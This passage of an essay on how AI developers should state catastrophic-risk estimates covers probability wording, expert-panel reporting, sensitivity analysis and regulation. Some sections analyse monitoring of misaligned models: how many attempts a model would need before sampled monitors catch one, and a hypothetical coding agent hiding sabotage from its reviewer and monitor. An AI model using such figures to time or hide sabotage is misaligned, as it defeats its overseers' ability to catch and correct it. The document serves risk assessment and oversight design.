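Words can also suggest what to do. In *The directionality of verbal probability expressions* (1999), Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people whether a patient should try a treatment. About nine in ten said yes if there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did if this was "quite uncertain", even though people gave the two phrases similar probabilities of around 30%. "Very low but not negligible" combines a phrase that plays down the risk with one that draws attention to it. A reader who focuses on "very low"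 might stop worrying, while one who focuses on "not negligible" might want another safeguard.

### Official scales below 1%

American and British intelligence agencies now have scales like the IPCC's:

| IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain, 99–100% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95–100% |
| Very likely, 90–100% | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% |
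| Likely, 66–100% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% |
| About as likely as not, 33–66% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40–50% |
| Unlikely, 0–33% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% |
| Very unlikely, 0–10% | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, 0–5% |

The scales use different terms for the same probability. A 3% chance is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale but "almost no chance" on the one used in American intelligence. A company that adopted one of these scales would therefore have to say which.

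Even so, a scale makes an argument in words easier to check. Anthropic has a four-step argument that it would stop most harm from misaligned models inside the company. A model intent on harm would likely make many attempts, many of those would likely happen where monitors are looking, the monitors would likely catch at least one, and staff would then likely prevent the harm. On the US scale, "likely" means at most 80%, and multiplying four steps at 80% gives only 41%, which is too low to count as "likely". To call the conclusion "likely" on that scale, Anthropic would have to claim a higher probability for at least some of the steps.

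*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives some figures that bear on the second step. The more thorough of Anthropic's two monitors samples only 0.2% of one broad category of internal traffic. If it samples at random, a model would have to make about 350 attempts in that category before the monitor had an even chance of reading one. The other monitor, which sees only the model's output, samples 5% of some tool-using traffic, and at that rate 14 attempts would be enough. Outsiders can calculate this because Anthropic gave the rates as numbers.

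The scales are much less useful for rare catastrophes. The biology experts put the probability of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Both are a "remote chance" on the UK scale, so the wording would stay the same despite the fivefold increase. The US scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 0.3%. The IPCC's wording could change at 1%, but it has a single phrase for probabilities below that, so 0.9% would be described the same way as the 0.02% that AI experts gave for extinction by 2030.

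Some fields have words for smaller probabilities. European medicine leaflets call a side effect "uncommon" if it affects between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 patients, "rare" down to 1 in 10,000, and "very rare" below that. Regulators can place a side effect on this scale by counting the patients who had it, but nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting cases.

Patients also misread the words. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (2004), Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry told people taking statins about the risk of inflammation of the pancreas. Those who read that it was "rare" put their chance at 18% on average, while those who read "0.04%" put it at 2.1%. The number brought estimates much closer to the truth, but they were still about fifty times too high. A company that writes "0.04%"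 can't assume that readers will grasp how small it is, and may need to add a comparison.

These scales also describe how likely an event is, while Anthropic's "low risk" refers to expected harm. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths has the same expected death toll as a certainty of a thousand deaths. Readers can't use a likelihood scale to convert the rating into a probability unless Anthropic separates the probability from the size of the harm.

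### False precision and accountability

The best argument for words is that a number might mostly reflect how the question was asked, as the public's estimates of extinction risk seem to. If Anthropic asked its staff about sabotage and published an average of 0.03%, readers might take it for a measurement, even though a different form of question would have produced 0.5%. A published figure also anchors everyone who estimates the same risk later, including the reviewers.

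Numbers may also affect the people who produce them. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). When participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor estimators. But when they received estimates from others, those given numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those given words, and more interested in gathering more information. This is evidence against the fear that decision-makers will treat any number as settled fact, though the participants weren't considering probabilities as small as 0.1%.

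Words also discard information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from the intelligence tournament to match common verbal categories, including the seven that US analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. This suggests that companies should use numbers for the parts of an argument that people can estimate well, such as how often a monitor misses an attack. The study doesn't show that anyone can tell 0.1% from 0.3%, because the tournament's questions were about ordinary political events.

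*When unlikely outcomes occur* (2019), by Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark, suggests that a company worried about the embarrassment of a wrong forecast is safer giving a number than using words. When an event happened despite a forecast that it was unlikely, people lost less trust in the forecaster if the forecast had been a number. Many people hear "unlikely" as a prediction that the event won't happen, whereas "20%" makes it clear that the event could happen one time in five.

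A company can be held to a verbal rating, up to a point. In August, Anthropic admitted that its February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons had been too favourable, and changed it from "very low" to "low". From May 2025 to April 2026, the outside workers who give feedback on its models had used them without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people had taken part in some 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic changed the rating even though a later search found no worrying misuse.

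Anthropic was honest to issue the correction when it could have kept quiet. But the correction replaces one undefined word with another, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the missing filters made an attack slightly more likely or ten times more likely. That increase might be easier to estimate than the total risk, because it depends on what the filters normally stop and how many of the 50,000 people might have wanted to misuse the models.

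Anthropic's original reason for leaving out a number was that its staff couldn't agree on a precise one. Anthropic could use a method such as IDEA and publish their separate estimates without needing them to agree. If five people who had read all the evidence gave 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, a government would learn that one of them put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 50, and could ask that person why.

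## What must an estimate state, and which decisions can it support?

A government would learn more from five separate answers by Anthropic's staff than from the phrase "very low risk". But it still wouldn't know whether the five people had the same catastrophe in mind, which safeguards they had assumed, or how many of them owned shares in the company. Analysts in other fields have long published estimates that outsiders can check, and AI risk estimates could usefully include much of the same information.

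### Borrowed standards

Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) sets out rules for publishing experts' judgements. Reviewers must be able to see every answer and repeat the calculation. The analyst must test the experts on questions with known answers, use a method that rewards them for saying what they think, and avoid deciding in advance whose opinion counts. Analysts who follow these rules usually publish the experts' names and answers, but not who gave which answer. Withholding that information frees experts to disagree with their employers, but it can also hide that one company's employees gave all the low figures. Labelling each answer with the expert's type of employer would solve this if the panel is large enough.

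In *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996), the Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described six levels of detail at which analysts treat uncertainty. For the company with the code-writing agent, they might look like this:

| Level | What the analyst reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard exists | The agent could sabotage the code |
| 1 | The worst case | It destroys the product and every backup |
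| 2 | A plausible upper bound | A loss above $20 million is hard to imagine |
| 3 | A best estimate | A 12% chance of losing about $4 million |
| 4 | One curve with a probability for every size of loss | A 12% chance of losing over $1 million and a 2% chance of losing over $10 million |
| 5 | Several such curves | One curve for each panellist |

The curve at level 4 mixes randomness with ignorance, and level 5 separates them. More detail isn't always better. If the company can deny the agent access to the backups with no downside, it should do so at level 0, without asking anyone for a probability.

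A third standard rates the evidence behind a number. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed it in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990) and called it NUSAP, for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The panel's estimate might have a numeral of 12, a unit of per cent per year, and a spread of 5 to 20. The assessment is the analyst's judgment of how reliable the figure is, and the pedigree rates where it came from. In a version that Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues published in 2005, analysts score each input from 0 to 4 on several criteria. For data quality, a large sample of direct measurements scores 4, a small sample 3, a figure derived from a model 2, an educated guess 1, and crude speculation 0.

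The scores are themselves judgements, and an average of them can hide one very weak input among several strong ones. Van der Sluijs and colleagues therefore plot each input's score against its influence on the result. An input with weak evidence and a strong influence needs attention first.

These standards give little guidance on estimates that go out of date, which is a bigger problem for AI than for dams or reactors. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing the assumptions behind every input, along with the evidence for each assumption and the analysts' confidence in it. Their workshop participants mostly wanted to update estimates in response to new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model or an unfamiliar kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. The participants also warned that a risk model covering a few scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total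 risk, so a report should list what the model leaves out.

### The "5 to 20%" estimate, rewritten

Suppose the sabotage panel expects the agent to make about six serious attempts in a year. The company's human reviewer and automated monitor, which miss 10% and 20% of attempts, would together let through 2% if their mistakes were unrelated. The chance that at least one of the six attempts gets through is then

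1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%

This is close to 11.6%, the average of the panellists' own answers. A full report could fit on a page:

| What to state | The panel's report |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3 of the agent, with permission to change the company's code |
| Safeguards | A person reviews every change, and a monitor reads every session |
| Period and harm | At least one change in 2027 that the agent hides from its reviewer and that costs over $1 million |
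| Estimate | 11.6% |
| What the range means | 5 to 20% is the spread between five people's answers, not any one person's uncertainty |
| Measured inputs | The miss rates of the reviewer and the monitor, each from a separate set of 200 planted attempts |
| Judged inputs | The number of real attempts, and whether the reviewer and the monitor miss the same ones |
| People and interests | Two company engineers who own its shares, one employee of the agent's developer, and two outside researchers with no ties to either |
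| Answers and aggregation | Engineers 5% and 8%, developer's employee 10%, outsiders 15% and 20%; plain average |
| Calibration | On 20 test questions, the panel's 90% ranges contained 71 of 100 true values |
| Sensitivity | 6% with three attempts and 22% with twelve; 0% to 47% depending on how far the two safeguards' mistakes overlap |
| Left out | Accidents, outsiders who take over the agent, and attacks on the monitor itself |
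| What would change it | A new version of the agent, a week without review, or evidence that the safeguards miss the same attempts |

The original range didn't show that the people with a stake in the agent gave the three lowest answers. This pattern gives the company a reason to ask the outsiders what worries them, though it doesn't prove bias, since the engineers also know the code best.

The report also suggests that the experts' disagreement matters less than the one untested assumption, which is about how much the safeguards' mistakes overlap. The experts' answers range from 5% to 20%, but changing that assumption could put the figure anywhere from 0% to 47%. The company can test it by running 200 planted attempts past both safeguards. Both should miss about four of the same attempts if their mistakes are unrelated, and about 20 if the monitor misses everything the reviewer misses. If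 both miss ten, the estimate would rise to about 26%. The company would probably learn more from this test than from asking a sixth expert.

### Checking a model without outcomes

The workshop participants had no full substitute for a record of AI catastrophes, but Jackson and colleagues describe several partial checks.

The sensitivity analysis in the panel's report shows which inputs deserve more work. If the reviewer's true miss rate is 9% or 11% instead of 10%, the estimate moves only to 10% or 12%, so the company gains little by measuring that rate more precisely. But changing one input at a time can understate the uncertainty. With twelve attempts and complete overlap, the chance of an incident is 72%, far above what either change produces alone. Keeping a model small limits the number of pairs of inputs that might be related, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

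A second check is whether the inputs rank in the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. Analysts can measure importance with Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among its causes. Suppose AI raises the number of attacks from 100 to 150 and the share that succeed from 5% to 10%, so successful attacks rise from 5 to 15. Raising the number of attacks first adds 2.5 successes, and raising the success rate then adds 7.5. In the opposite order, each change adds 5. Averaging the two orders attributes 3.75 of the extra successes to the number of attacks and 6.25 to the success rate. If the success rate ranks first whichever experts the analyst uses, a government can be more confident about where to concentrate its defences. However, the experts may share a mistake, and the model they are all using may have the wrong structure.

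Backtesting means running a model on past years and comparing its results with what happened. For a cyberattack model, an analyst could enter the AI systems and defences of 2024 and see whether the model reproduces that year's losses. The participants expected this to be hard because sources give very different figures for the damage. A model can also match the recorded losses because its builders already knew them and adjusted the inputs to fit, so they should settle the inputs before looking at the losses.

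Researchers can test parts of a model even when they can't test the whole. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, tested one input to Righetti's estimate of epidemics. But a model's total can be inaccurate even when its parts are accurate. The company measured both of its miss rates correctly and still couldn't rule out a total of 0% or 47%.

Finally, several teams can model the same risk in different ways. Weather forecasters give more weight to models with better past forecasts. For AI catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues suggest looking at what the models agree on instead. Suppose two models estimate how much damage three safeguards would prevent each year, and each safeguard costs $2.5 million a year:

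| Safeguard | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger monitoring | $3 million | $30 million |
| Limits on the agent's access | $2 million | $20 million |
| Staff training | $0.5 million | $5 million |

The models' estimates differ tenfold, but both models rank the safeguards in the same order, so a company with money for only one should choose monitoring. The estimates don't determine how much to spend, because the first justifies buying only monitoring and the second justifies buying all three. Agreement on the ranking is weaker evidence when the teams consulted the same experts or left out the same routes to harm.

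### What a hundredfold range can decide

An estimate can be too vague for one decision but precise enough for another. Suppose an AI failure would do $100 billion of damage, and the best available estimate of its probability is between 0.01% and 1% a year. The expected damage is then between $10 million and $1 billion a year.

Anywhere in the range, a safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk would prevent at least $5 million of expected damage. It would be worth buying at any probability above 0.004%, so the decision to buy it doesn't require a better estimate.

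If the safeguard costs $50 million instead, it is worth buying only if the probability is above 0.1%, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. A government would then have to say which values in the range it considers likely. If it treats every order of magnitude between 0.01% and 1% as equally likely, the average probability is about 0.21%, so the safeguard is worth its price. On the same assumption, research that revealed the exact probability before the purchase would be worth up to about $15 million, because half the time it would show that the safeguard was not worth buying.

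These calculations count damage to everyone. A company considering only its own finances, and able to pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, would buy the $50 million safeguard only if the probability were above 1%, and the $2 million one only if it were above 0.04%. So a company and a regulator can agree on the probability and still disagree about which safeguards to buy.

Now suppose the law forbids any system with more than a 0.1% yearly chance of such a failure. The range crosses the limit, so the outcome depends on how the law treats ranges:

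| Figure the law compares with 0.1% | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the range | 0.01% | Allowed |
| Median | 0.1% | Exactly at the limit |
| Average | 0.21% | Forbidden |
| Upper end of the range | 1% | Forbidden |

A safeguard that halves the risk would bring the average down to 0.11%, still slightly over the limit, but a company would have to cut the risk to a tenth to satisfy a law that used the upper end. A law that used the lower end would reward vague estimates, since a company that reports "0 to 100%" would always pass. Overconfident estimates would have the advantage if the law used the upper end, which is one reason to publish how often the experts' ranges contained the true answer on test questions.

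The decisions an estimate can support depend on the kind of evidence behind it as well as its precision. A model that leaves out some routes to disaster can still justify a safeguard against the routes it includes, but a regulator can't use it to certify that the total risk is below 0.1%. Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that a lower bound may be enough to rank safeguards, but enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

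### What the rules ask for

None of the main rules for AI developers requires a numerical probability. The most detailed is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it promise to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk. The estimates may be in numbers or words, and one of the Code's examples is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". The companies also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

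AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance because companies have typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon, at which a company must add safeguards. The Code still relies heavily on these thresholds. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, but adding probabilities is optional.

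The reports that companies must send to the EU's AI Office cover much of the panel's one-page table. Companies have to explain their assumptions about how people will use the model, give test results with at least five random samples from each relevant test, and name the foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is close to a requirement for calibration results. But the reports don't have to include experts' individual answers or the method for combining them, so a company could report "unlikely" without revealing that one of its five experts said 20%.

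The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, including by recalling models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few companies, the AI Office could plausibly read every report closely, but it may be hard to compare them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) found that companies' differing risk tiers made it difficult to see the overall risk or each developer's contribution to it.

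California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish their assessments. Jackson and colleagues describe the law as defining such a risk by the size of the harm but largely leaving the method of assessment open. Under that definition, the $100 billion failure would count as a catastrophic risk whether its probability was 0.01% or 1%.

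Anthropic's policy used to be firmer. In early versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the commitment to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

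The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect in July. It requires a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk from other companies' models, its board and an internal oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer decide.

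A decision can depend on whether an estimate measures absolute or marginal risk. Suppose a new model has a 0.5% chance of enabling a catastrophe, but a competitor already sells one that is nearly as dangerous, so releasing the new model adds only 0.01%. The release would exceed a 0.1% limit on absolute risk but fall within the same limit on marginal risk. If ten companies each added 0.08%, they would all stay within the marginal limit while together adding about 0.8%. Anthropic promises to say so when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if its own contribution is small.

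### Should a limit on risk be binding?

Regulators in other industries set limits on probabilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear rules treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

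How strict such a limit is depends on what it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. This barely changed the total risk allowed, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million. Anyone setting a limit for AI would likewise have to specify which harms it includes, over what period, and whether it covers one model or the whole industry.

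Limits from other industries vary too widely to settle how strict a limit for AI should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly probability of one in a million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations treat one in a billion as unacceptable. On some current estimates, AI would exceed even the British limit. The biology experts raised their yearly probability of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by 1.2 percentage points if AI matched expert virologists. That increase is 12,000 times the British figure, which applies to a much smaller disaster. Either AI is far more dangerous than anything these regulators permit, or experts' guesses about AI are not comparable with engineers' calculations about industrial accidents. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis.

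They favour defining limits on AI risk, but think that for now these limits should "inform", not "determine", decisions, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They consider tests of what a model can do much less uncertain. In their view, a company should therefore decide how much risk is too much, use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit, and base most of its decisions on tests for those capabilities. If a model's estimated risk exceeds the limit anyway, the company could have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests.

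The indirect route still relies on bad estimates, because the company needs one to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. But the company makes that estimate earlier, when no finished model is waiting for release and outsiders have time to argue about it.

Touzet and colleagues outline a stricter process, in which developers must model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before certifying an AI system. They point out that nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries became much safer as they adopted rigorous risk management. However, all five industries they studied use both probabilities and fixed requirements that don't depend on any estimate. An AI equivalent is a rule that no agent may have access to the company's backups, which an inspector can check without knowing the probability of sabotage.

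The best argument for binding limits is that without them, a company can decide what risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. A developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model and then gets an estimate of 0.3% will be tempted to decide that 0.3% is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give this danger as one reason to define limits at all.

A regulator could borrow a compromise from British safety law, which sets two limits on risk. Above the higher limit, an activity is forbidden. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If the limits for the $100 billion failure were 0.01% and 1%, the whole estimated range would fall between them. The company would have to buy the $2 million safeguard, and probably the $50 million one too, because even at 0.05% it costs only twice the damage it prevents,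 which is hard to call grossly disproportionate. Nobody would need to know the exact probability, but the same problem would return if the estimated range extended across the higher limit.

A strict numerical limit already makes sense for frequent failures such as data leaks, because a regulator can count them and see whether a company has exceeded the limit. For catastrophes, a limit that triggers a duty to act seems more defensible for now than one that automatically bans or approves a model.

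### The temptation to report low numbers

Any limit gives companies a reason to report low estimates, and a risk model with many steps makes this easy. Suppose a model multiplies the probabilities of six steps and gets a 0.12% chance of catastrophe, and the limit is 0.1%. Lowering each step's probability by a twentieth, for example from 40% to 38%, reduces the total to 0.088%. A reviewer could not show that any one of these changes was unreasonable.

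Koessler and colleagues suggest several defences. Regulators could check the estimates or make their own, require companies to use outside assessors, or give each step of the model to a different person. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily aim for a particular total. Because the steps are often linked, the company would have to tell each assessor which earlier steps had succeeded.

A company that is tempted to understate a risk can do so just as easily in words, by choosing "very low" over "low". A number makes the understatement easier to notice, because a reviewer who puts the same six steps through the same model and gets 0.12% can say exactly where the two estimates differ.

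Independent review therefore seems necessary, but reviewers can have interests too. The workshop participants thought no organisation should both help a developer build its risk model and later audit it. Jackson and colleagues raise the possibility of assigning evaluators at random, which would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one. Evaluators known for warning about AI may also have a reputation to protect, so they should publish their interests and test results, as the original experts do.

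Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and seeks to avoid organisations whose income depends entirely on similar firms. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. But the policy requires an outside review only if the Trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The February version also required feedback from "separate internal reviewers". The July version calls only for comprehensive internal feedback, which people who worked on the report could presumably provide.

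Reviewers also need information that a company may have good reasons to keep secret. A complete model of a biological attack would help an attacker, and a company that discloses a danger before fixing it may face a lawsuit. The workshop participants suggested publishing the general findings, giving the detailed inputs only to trusted technical bodies, and protecting companies that report problems in good faith. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because airlines were reluctant to send safety data directly to their regulator. An AI version could collect reports of failed sabotage attempts from many companies. The sabotage panel could then use these reports to estimate how many attempts to expect, instead of guessing six.
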